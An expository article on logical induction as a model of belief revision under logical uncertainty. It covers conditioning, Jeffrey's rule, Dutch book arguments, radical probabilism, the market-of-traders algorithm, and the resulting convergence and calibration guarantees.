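# Logical induction as a non-Bayesian model of belief revision

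## Conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and uncertainty about logic

Logical induction is a mathematical model of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign and revise probabilities for statements of logic and arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as market prices and requires only that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit from them.

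The model has no rule for turning one day's beliefs into the next day's. It therefore departs from what *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes as the Bayesian establishment view, on which a rational person may start from any coherent set of probabilities but must then revise them by conditioning. Not every Bayesian accepts the requirement to condition. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose work on belief change matters most here, held that conditioning is right in some situations and wrong in many others.

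### Conditioning and rigidity

To condition on a proposition B is to learn B for certain and then give every other proposition A the probability it previously had on the supposition of B:

P_new(A) = P_old(A|B) = P_old(A and B) / P_old(B)

If someone assigns a 40% probability to wind tomorrow and 30% to both wind and rain, they should assign a 75% probability to rain after learning that it is windy.

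In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for conditioning on B to be the right way to update. The person must now fully believe B, and the probabilities conditional on B must be the same after the change as before it. The second condition is called rigidity. If B now has probability 1, then P_new(A) equals P_new(A|B), and rigidity makes that equal to P_old(A|B). Without rigidity the rule does not follow, because the axioms of probability relate beliefs held at one time and don't determine how today's conditional probabilities should affect tomorrow's. Rigidity is easy to overlook because it holds in textbook cases. For example, finding out that it is windy does not normally change one's opinion of how often wind brings rain.

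### Evidence short of certainty

Jeffrey objected mainly to the other condition, full belief in B. He borrowed an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that a recording of Shakespeare features either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each about 50%. After hearing it, the listener is about 90% sure it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound produced the shift, but the listener could not put it into a sentence, and would not recognise the (immensely long) sentence if someone else wrote it out. So the listener has no proposition to condition on. Jeffrey thought this was typical of how people recognise faces, handwriting and food, and saw nothing irrational in it.

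His replacement drops certainty and keeps rigidity, both for B and for not-B:

P_new(A) = P_new(B)·P_old(A|B) + P_new(¬B)·P_old(A|¬B)

A cloth seen in dim light illustrates Jeffrey's rule. Suppose that before looking, an observer thinks the cloth is 50% likely to be red, and that a red cloth has a 90% chance of coming from a certain workshop, while a cloth of any other colour has a 20% chance. The probability that the workshop made it is then 55%. If a glance raises the probability of red to 80%, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, for the workshop. If the glance had made the observer certain that the cloth was red, the second term would be zero and the answer would be 90%, as in ordinary conditioning.

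The rule extends to any partition, meaning any list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. But if the alternatives are fine enough to settle every question under discussion, rigidity holds trivially, and any change in probabilities that raises none from zero counts as an instance of the rule. Jeffrey noted that using such a fine partition amounts to starting again from nothing. The rule is informative only when someone can say that the experience bore on a coarse partition, such as red and not red, and on nothing else.

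### Why the order matters

In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski illustrates a further difficulty with two propositions, A and B, that are each 50% likely and somewhat correlated. He then applies Jeffrey's rule twice, first to move B to 60% and then to move A to 60%. The first step multiplies the two B cells by 60/50 and the two not-B cells by 40/50. Because A and B are correlated, this also raises A to 52%, so the second step multiplies the A cells by 60/52 and the not-A cells by 40/48.

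| | A and B | B only | A only | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Set P(B) to 60% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% | 52% | 60% |
| Then set P(A) to 60% | 41.54% | 20% | 18.46% | 20% | 60% | 61.54% |
| Both steps in the opposite order | 41.54% | 18.46% | 20% | 20% | 61.54% | 60% |
| Two 60:40 likelihood ratios, either order | 42.86% | 19.05% | 19.05% | 19.05% | 61.90% | 61.90% |

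The starting table and the two instructions are symmetric in A and B, yet P(B) ends near 61.5% and P(A) at 60%. Reversing the order of the instructions swaps these results. The order matters because each instruction sets a final probability of 60%, so the size of the update depends on the probability before it. Moving B from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5, while moving A from 52% to 60% multiplies its odds by only about 1.38.

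According to Demski, Jeffrey regarded this as a defect and preferred to specify the push. One states how much more likely the experience was if B is true than if B is false, say 60:40, multiplies the B cells by 60 and the rest by 40, and rescales so the total is 100%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued for the same method, called virtual evidence because the model includes only this ratio and nothing that represents what the person observed. The first 60:40 update on B gives the same numbers as Jeffrey's rule. A second, on A, gives the last row of the table, where A and B are both 61.9%. The result is the same whichever update comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

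Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports that Jeffrey's own treatment of successive updates contains a subtle error about "relevance quotients", the ratios of new probability to old. Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed it in print. The table illustrates how using such quotients can go wrong. In the first step they are 1.2 for B and 0.8 for not-B. Reusing these values for A and not-A in the second step would make the four cells add up to 100.8%.

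Virtual evidence is useful for combining expert opinions. In Demski's example, a metallurgist's tests on an ancient artefact favour a terrestrial origin over an alien one by 4:1, while an anthropologist's reading of its style favours aliens by 2:1. Together they favour a terrestrial origin by 2:1, so someone who began at 3:1 for that origin ends at 6:1, without knowing what either expert saw. The method requires the two opinions to be independent. Because the model does not represent the evidence, the usual definition of independence does not apply, and Demski concedes that the meaning of independence here is "a bit murky".

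### Dutch books and the planned update

The traditional argument for obeying rules like these appeals to betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book, and that a converse theorem from 1955 protects those who obey the axioms, provided the bets are suitably restricted. The encyclopedia gives the simple example of an agent who is 51% confident of a sentence and 51% confident of its negation. The agent will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

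The argument so far concerns beliefs at a single time. David Lewis extended it to changes of belief, and Paul Teller first published Lewis's version in the 1970s. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case with three wagers, restated here in terms of A and B. An agent gives B a probability of 20%, and A a probability of 50% given B, but plans to move to 60% on A if B turns out true. The bookie first sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if B is true. The bookie also buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a $1 bet on A that is void if B is false. If B is false, the agent loses the 2 cents paid for the ticket. If B is true, the agent gains 8 cents on the ticket, and the bookie sells back the $1 bet on A for 60 cents. The two bets on A cancel, but the agent sold at 50 cents and bought at 60, so the agent loses 10 cents on them and 2 cents overall.

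Only a plan to move to exactly 50%, the old conditional probability, avoids this. The same reasoning applies to uncertain evidence. An agent who plans how to respond to a shift in the probability of B must plan to satisfy rigidity, and therefore to follow Jeffrey's rule.

The weak point is the word "plans". The bookie has to buy the first bet on A before anyone knows whether B is true, and the purchase is good only if the agent's price later rises. If the agent were going to move to 40% instead, the bookie would need to sell first and buy later. So the bookie must know in advance how the agent will update. Gallow shows why this matters in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Someone who is 60% confident of a proposition may buy a $1 bet on it for 60 cents, drop to 40% when new evidence comes in, and then buy a $1 bet against it for 60 cents, losing 20 cents for certain. This loss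 doesn't show that the change in confidence was irrational, because no bookie with only the agent's information could have predicted it. Gallow adds that an agent who picks new beliefs at random is safe from this kind of book.

Picking beliefs at random is hardly good reasoning, so that last point shows how little the argument proves. It shows that updates should be rigid only when they are planned, and even then it has to assume that the things one might learn are mutually exclusive. Gallow shows that when they overlap, a bookie can make a Dutch book against people who do condition.

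### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey called his position radical probabilism. It holds that rational belief change need not be conditioning on anything learned for certain. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes him as saying that there can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots". The view goes further than Jeffrey's rule, which still assumes rigidity. In the 1983 essay, Jeffrey treats conditioning and his own rule as each correct where its conditions hold and unjustified where they fail. The gap in the Dutch book argument allows for radical probabilism. If a person changes their beliefs, including their conditional probabilities, in a way they could not have foreseen, a bookie could not have exploited the change.

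An obvious worry is that any change of belief is now allowed. Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, considers two versions of this worry. The first is that Jeffrey cannot both call probabilities subjective and rank some judgments above others. The second is that a decision theory built on such probabilities has no normative force. Zynda argues that Jeffrey can answer both, but a mathematical reply is more useful for what follows.

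Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, assumes no model of belief change. He treats degrees of belief as market prices and asks when a trader could make a riskless profit between today and tomorrow. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's probability of A is 70%, and another pays $1 if tomorrow's probability of A is 70% and A is also true. Tomorrow, either both tickets will be worth nothing, or the first will be worth $1 and the second 70 cents. To rule out a riskless profit, the second ticket's price today must be 70% of the first's, which means that today's probability of A, given that tomorrow's will be 70%, must be 70%. The same holds for every other figure. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, so a person's probability may end up anywhere tomorrow, but they can't expect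 today that it will be higher on average.

Jeffrey's rule is neither sufficient for coherence over time nor always necessary. It is not sufficient because every possible change could respect rigidity and still raise B, in which case a trader would buy B today. Skyrms also identifies a situation in which the rule is required. Suppose that after the glance in dim light one will see the cloth in daylight, and that between now and then one learns its colour and nothing else. The final belief about the workshop will be 90% if the cloth is red and 20% if it is not. An agent who is 80% sure of red in the meantime must then be at 76% on the workshop, the figure that Jeffrey's rule gave. This argument for the rule fails without the assumption that one learns only the colour.

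Over an unending series of days, the averaging condition forces beliefs to converge. The standard theorem relies on countable additivity, an axiom about infinite collections of propositions that a betting argument can justify only if bettors may place infinitely many bets. Skyrms credits Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) with recovering a version of the result for agents who make finitely many bets at a time. This matters because convergence constrains the whole sequence of beliefs, even for a follower of Jeffrey, who has given up any rule for single steps.

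Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, examines how rigidity can fail. Bradley argues that conditional beliefs can change without the person having learned any fact that explains the change, and he offers a formal rule for one kind of case. Rigidity can also fail when a change in ordinary beliefs gives grounds for revising conditional ones. The glance at the cloth might prompt someone to think about how the workshop dyes its goods, and they could then no longer rely on the 90%. Bradley concludes that conditioning and its relatives are tools in an "art of judgment" and not valid rules of inference. This fairly describes the position Jeffrey's approach leads to, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to build a reasoner.

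### Doubt about logic

In all these examples the uncertainty is about the world. Jeffrey's rule does not address logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program one knows but whose output one does not. If the output depends on a coin toss, one has to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical, and one could work out the output by thinking for long enough, without observing anything.

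Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logic. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because a provable statement follows from any statement. The axioms say that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. In general, a coherent agent must believe every consequence of its beliefs, however long the proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Virtual evidence does not remove it, since multiplying a probability of 1 by a likelihood ratio and rescaling gives 1 again.

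The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker notion of coherence for limited reasoners. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once the person has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, when the person may only strongly suspect that the implication holds.

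Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), shows that the problem also arises in ordinary science. Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose when he found that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. He was already certain of the anomaly, so conditioning on it would have changed nothing. On Garber's account, he learned that the theory entailed the anomaly, which a logically omniscient agent would have known from the start. Garber also finds logical omniscience an absurd standard, because failing to know the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

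Garber considers two ways for a Bayesian to learn logic. The first is to condition on "h entails e", but that requires the entailment to have had a probability below 1, which coherence seems to forbid. The second is to let the probabilities evolve, repairing them whenever a new entailment is discovered and treating coherence as a goal for the end of inquiry. Garber rejects the second model, partly because it gives so little guidance. A person can restore coherence in ways that raise the hypothesis's probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. He prefers to add entailments to the language as new basic sentences about which a coherent agent may be unsure. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no solution of this kind can work for old evidence.

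The betting argument for logical omniscience has much the same weakness as the one for conditioning. An agent who assigns 10% probability to a true statement about a distant digit of pi is formally open to a sure loss. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, making the Dutch book may require knowing a very complicated logical truth, and a bookie who has not computed the digit does not know which side to take. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the ban on Dutch books to cover only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can construct.

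## How a market of traders sets and moves the prices

To state this weaker ban exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues need to define the bets on offer and a way to value bets that may never be settled. They do both by describing a market.

### Shares, prices and proofs

Traders can buy shares in each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The language of arithmetic is enough for most purposes, since it can express famous conjectures and claims about what a given program will output. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) considers two programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. Traders might then buy shares in the sentence "the other program cooperates".

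Every day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day. The market is the whole sequence of daily prices. An algorithm must be able to compute the prices, but they need not be coherent, so a sentence might cost 60 cents and its negation 70 cents on the same day.

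By posting prices, a reasoner can state what it believes now without first working out everything it could. A reasoner that has not yet computed a distant digit of pi can price "the digit is even" at 50 cents today and correct the price tomorrow.

Proofs come from outside the market through the deductive process, a slowly growing list of proved sentences that the reasoner sees day by day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The list could instead describe the pixels of a camera image, and the same method would then learn patterns in what the camera records.

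Before a proof arrives, the model values a share using plausible worlds. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false, obeys the Boolean connectives ("and", "or", "not" and so on) and agrees with everything proved so far. It may still be inconsistent in less obvious ways. For example, the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 in some plausible world until the deductive process lists a theorem that excludes this. The digit can't be both a 7 and not a 7 in any plausible world, because that would violate the rules for "and" and "not".

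The standard is this low so that an algorithm can apply it. For any finite set of sentences, a truth table shows which combinations of truth values remain plausible, but no algorithm can tell in general whether a sentence is consistent with the axioms of arithmetic. Boolean logic is therefore enough to value shares this way, without logical omniscience.

### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. On day n, for each sentence it trades, it supplies a formula that gives the number of shares to buy as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means a sale. The trader must produce its formulas in polynomial time, so the number of computing steps it takes on day n can't exceed some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit for convenience. A stricter limit would give a reasoner that learns less but needs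 less computing time.

A trader can profit without estimating whether a sentence is true or interpreting what it means. One trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share at 40 cents and sells a tenth of a share at 50 cents, gaining one cent in every plausible world.

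Another trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. On balance it pays $2.47. Its net worth afterwards depends on the world:

| "1+1=2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | $0.53 |
| True | False | $1.53 |
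| False | True | −$6.47 |
| False | False | −$5.47 |

If the deductive process has listed neither sentence, all four rows are plausible and the trader may be down by $6.47. Once "1+1=2" is on the list, only the first two rows remain plausible, and the trader is ahead in both.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader's net worth is lowest on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 10 its ten shares are worth $10 and have cost $5. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit.

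A trader can also exploit the reasoner's prices when they are jointly unreasonable, even for sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose two sentences are unprovable, but the axioms prove that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the deductive process lists the disjunction ("the first or the second"), the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat the purchase forever.

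A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The criterion allows traders to win large sums, as long as their winnings are bounded. In another respect it is stricter than a ban on Dutch books, because exploitation doesn't require a guaranteed gain. A trader exploits the market if its losses are bounded in every plausible world and its worth grows without bound in at least some of them.

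### Why orders must vary continuously with price

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the reasoner has to take those orders into account when it sets the prices, so it may have no good price to choose. For example, a trader might buy one share of a sentence whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one whenever it is 50 cents or more. This trader buys or sells at every price, so no price clears the market.

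The problem is worst when the sentence is about its own price, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The trader buys the sentence if the price is below 50 cents, which makes it true, and sells it at any other price, which makes it false. With a new sentence of this kind each day, the trader would earn at least 50 cents on every one. If the criterion counted traders like this, no market could satisfy it.

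Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to be continuous functions of the prices. A permitted version of the same trader might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51, and scale its order evenly in between, so it orders nothing at 50 cents. More generally, a continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement as letting traders see prices with only finite precision, so that a small enough change in a price barely affects their orders.

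### An algorithm that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion, and they construct such a market from three subroutines.

The first, the market maker, takes a single trader's formulas for the day and looks for prices at which that trader can't profit. Imagine starting with any set of prices and adjusting each one by the number of shares the trader would order at those prices:

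adjusted price = max(0, min(1, price + shares ordered))

Adding the number of shares ordered to each price, with sales counted as negative, raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can only buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can make a profit.

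The theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, so the market maker tries one list of fractional prices after another until one is close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These gains never total more than $1, so the trader does not exploit the market.

This deals with one trader, but the criterion covers all polynomial-time traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. One trader's unlimited losses could then cancel another's unlimited gains. The second subroutine, the budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget and scaling down any order that could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world. The amount left is the original budget plus any gains or minus any losses so far. If a trader started with $1, has gained $1 and places an order that could lose $4, the budgeter halves the order. A trader that would already have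 lost its whole budget in some plausible world has to stop trading.

The third subroutine is the trading firm, which works through a list of all polynomial-time traders. The list pairs every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid strategy in time is treated as placing no order. On day n the firm combines the first n traders. There is no way to know how much money each one needs to risk, so the firm runs each of them with every whole-dollar budget and gives trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the traders' combined losses can never exceed $2.

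If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would also exploit the market. But the market maker sets each day's prices in response to the firm's combined order so that the firm's total gain stays below $1. Therefore no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

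### How a price moves

A simplified illustration with two traders and one sentence shows how these parts affect a belief. At price p the first trader orders 10(0.7 − p) shares, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. The second orders 30(0.4 − p). The two orders cancel when

10(0.7 − p) + 30(0.4 − p) = 0

which gives a price of 0.475. At this price the first trader buys 2.25 shares and the second sells 2.25.

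Suppose the budgeter has been limiting the size of the first trader's order. The deductive process now proves several unrelated sentences that this trader had bought at low prices, and the gains let it double its order to 20(0.7 − p). The orders now cancel at 0.52, so the reasoner's probability for the sentence rises from 47.5% to 52%, although the deductive process has proved nothing new about that sentence.

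The price is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.4, the prices at which the two traders would neither buy nor sell, and past success has increased the first trader's weight. Bayesian reasoners who average several hypotheses also give more weight to those that have predicted well. But each of their hypotheses has to assign probabilities to everything the reasoner might observe, while a trader can specialise in one kind of mispricing.

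The algorithm did not get 52% by looking up yesterday's probabilities conditional on the newly proved sentences, and nothing ensures that those would have given the same figure. Prices can also change on days when no useful proof arrives, because the firm adds a new trader every day and the existing traders have more time to compute. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that their algorithm's belief updates are "not very transparent", and they leave open the possibility of a more principled account of the individual steps.

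### Running time

"Logical Induction" (2016) gives no running time for the algorithm. It uses definitions chosen for clarity rather than speed, and the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which the paper leaves open. According to the paper, there is probably a trade-off between how much computing time the algorithm uses each day and how quickly prices settle, and later work could measure it.

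"Logical Induction" proves that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as arithmetic, no algorithm can supply a deadline for each provable sentence after which its price is sure to stay within a chosen distance of $1. With such an algorithm, one could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles somewhere below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability in such a theory, so no algorithm can supply the deadlines.

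"Logical Induction" does not propose logical inductors for practical use. It compares them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of predicting observations that no computer can carry out but that resembles many practical methods of combining forecasts. It leaves open the experimental question of whether a small collection of simple traders, with approximate prices, could learn useful logical patterns.

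### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion forbids only unlimited profit, so it allows any finite amount of bad pricing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would remain one if every price were set to zero on day 23. Traders could get valuable shares for free that day, but only a finite number of them.

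The proof has to deal with traders whose later orders depend on the altered prices. If a trader exploits one of the markets, we can replace the prices for the altered days in its formulas with constants equal to that market's prices on those days. After the altered days, the modified trader places the same orders in the other market as the original trader did in the first, and its net worth differs from the original's by at most a fixed amount. It therefore exploits the other market too.

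The criterion therefore doesn't require prices to change gradually or in any particular way from one day to the next. A sentence's price may fall from 90 cents to zero and return to 90 cents a day later. Conditioning could never produce the rise from zero, because a proposition with probability 0 keeps that probability whatever evidence arrives. This freedom also means that any finite record of beliefs, however foolish, could be the beginning of a logical inductor, so the criterion can't show that a reasoner has made a mistake so far. The algorithm fixes every price once someone has chosen the order of its lists, but another choice could give different prices that also satisfy the criterion.

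The criterion also applies to only one deductive process at a time. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant called this a mistake. They argued that a pricing method should have to satisfy the criterion for every deductive process, because otherwise someone who knew in advance what a particular process would prove could tailor the prices to it, using foreknowledge instead of induction. The paper's algorithm already meets this stronger requirement, because it takes the deductive process as an input and the proof works for any process.

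The argument arose from a puzzling result about the prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. No algorithm can compute these prices, but a reasoner that somehow posted them from the first day would be exploitable because it would know the answers too early. It would price at zero any sentence that the deductive process will eventually refute, so a trader able to generate such sentences could acquire ever larger holdings of them for free before the refutations arrived. The trader would risk nothing, and each day there would be a plausible world in which its holdings were worth more than ever.

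In unpublished work, the same participant described a weaker criterion that allows constant prices of this kind. As they remembered the proof, any method that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. If so, the two criteria differ only for prices tailored to a particular process.

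## What the criterion guarantees about beliefs over time

The criterion permits any finite stretch of foolish prices, but it constrains the sequence of prices as a whole. Garrabrant and colleagues derive its consequences by supposing that a market lacks some desirable property and describing an efficient trader that would exploit it. The results therefore hold for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces its prices. For simplicity, most of the traders below act abruptly when a price crosses a threshold. The proofs use traders whose orders change continuously around it.

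### Settling on a price

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each fall, sell it at the next rise, and gain at least 20 cents per cycle forever. The trader must cap its holdings, say at one share. If it bought 10 shares before its first sale, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, it would profit on every batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

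The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of a theorem approaches $1 and the price of a refutable sentence approaches zero. If the axioms rule out two sentences being true together, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate limits. Suppose two such sentences settled at 30 and 40 cents while "one or the other" settled at 60. Once the deductive process had ruled out both being true, a trader could buy the combined sentence for 60 cents and sell the separate ones for a total of 70, gaining 10 cents a day on holdings that cancel out in every plausible world. The limiting prices therefore form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

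Conditioning does not guarantee convergence, as Demski shows with a coin example in *Radical Probabilism*. A Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three, and starts with 50% on each, but the coin is fair. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and every tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, that difference returns to zero infinitely often. Each time, both hypotheses are back at 50% and the next toss raises one of them to two-thirds, so the probabilities never converge.

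The Bayesian can reply that the prior gave a fair coin probability zero, and that the probabilities would have converged in any world the prior allowed for. Demski imagines Jeffrey answering that the real world is never among a reasoner's hypotheses, because it is too big to fit in the reasoner's head. Even ideal reasoners face this problem, since two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other perfectly. The Bayesian then requires only that one of the hypotheses be the best. A prior that allowed for every possible bias would meet this weaker requirement here, and the estimate would settle at one half.

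But if the coin gives 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads, with each run five times as long as the last, the overall share of heads swings between about one-sixth and five-sixths forever, and so does any estimate based on it. The Bayesian could add a hypothesis for this pattern too. Demski is not sure who would win if one side kept finding counterexamples and the other kept adding hypotheses, but suspects that any prior with a fully general guarantee would be either "really dumb, or uncomputable".

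A logical inductor's price for a fixed sentence, such as "the coin favours heads", converges whatever the deductive process goes on to prove, whereas a Bayesian's convergence only has probability 1 according to the Bayesian's own prior. The logical inductor's guarantee doesn't cover "the next toss will land heads", because that refers to a different toss each day. The price of "the next toss will land heads" may vary forever, and should if the tosses follow a pattern.

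### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

A market could be right about every theorem in the limit just by pricing each sentence at $0 until its proof appeared and at $1 from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore look at the price of the nth sentence of a sequence on day n. A market prices a sequence in a timely manner if, for any margin of error, these prices stay within that margin of the right values once n is large enough.

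If a polynomial-time algorithm can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. This result is called provability induction. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it for any particular n. For large enough n, a logical inductor therefore gives the nth sentence a price near $1 on day n, even if the program needs far more than n days to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

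If the prices did not approach $1, a trader could wait for a day n on which the nth sentence cost less than, say, 95 cents, buy one share, hold it until the sentence was proved, and then start again. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than $1. The waits might be enormous, but the criterion sets no time limit on exploitation, so the theorem gives no date by which the prices will be close to $1.

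Provability induction also works for more than one sentence per day. It applies separately to the list of odd-numbered sentences and the list of even-numbered ones, so a logical inductor eventually keeps up with two sentences a day. By the same reasoning, it keeps up with any daily number of sentences that grows as a polynomial in n.

A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related, even when it can't tell which of them are true. It may not know whether the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but its prices for the three possibilities on day n will eventually total about $1. If they kept totalling 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and wait for one of them to pay $1.

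Some sequences have no pattern that the reasoner can find in time. Suppose the nth sentence states that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so fast that nobody could compute the digit in the nth sentence by day n. If the sequence is pseudorandom, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10%. Pseudorandom here means that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the frequency of 7s is anything other than 10%. Because the digits are fixed, a sequence can be pseudorandom only relative to a reasoner's resources.

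If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy on those days and gain an average of 2 cents a share, because about one share in ten would pay $1. The trader could limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share. The 10% figure depends on the assumption that these digits of pi are hard to predict. If an efficient rule could predict them better, traders could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it.

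### Calibration and feedback

Provability induction concerns whether a logical inductor finds the patterns that exist, whereas calibration concerns whether the patterns in its prices are real. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% probability turn out to be true.

Take an efficiently generated list of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let pᵢ be the price of sentence i on day i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Give each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, so that a weight of zero leaves it out. The average bias after n days is

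bias = [w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights must add up to infinity, and a polynomial-time rule must be able to produce them as continuous functions of the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for all such weights, zero is a limit point of the bias, meaning that the bias comes within any given distance of zero on infinitely many days. If the bias converges, it therefore converges to zero.

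Calibration follows from a particular choice of weights. Suppose the weights pick out the sentences priced between 79 and 81 cents, with a gradual cutoff at each end, and add up to infinity. If the weighted proportion of true sentences in this group converges, its limit is from 79% to 81%. If it does not converge, it still has a limit point in that range.

Unbiasedness is the more useful property, because a forecaster can fake calibration. If too small a share of its 80% claims are true, it can raise that share by giving 80% to some claims already known to be true. Weights that separated these claims from the rest would reveal the bias.

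Suppose the bias stayed below −10% from some day on, so that shares were on average at least 10 cents too cheap. A trader could buy a small lot each day, in proportion to the weights, until it had spent a fixed budget. It could then wait for the results and start again. With small enough lots, each round lasts long enough for the average underpricing to produce a profit. But if the bias kept returning to zero, a round might end without a profit, so the argument can't rule out a bias that swings back and forth.

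Such swings can happen even when the prices are as good as they could be. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own remote digit of pi, and every sentence in the cluster states that this digit is even, so they are all true or all false. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each sentence 50%. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or about 90%. If the fifth is then false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 are true, or about 10%. A reasoner who sensibly gives 50% will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50%, assuming that the digits are hard to predict.

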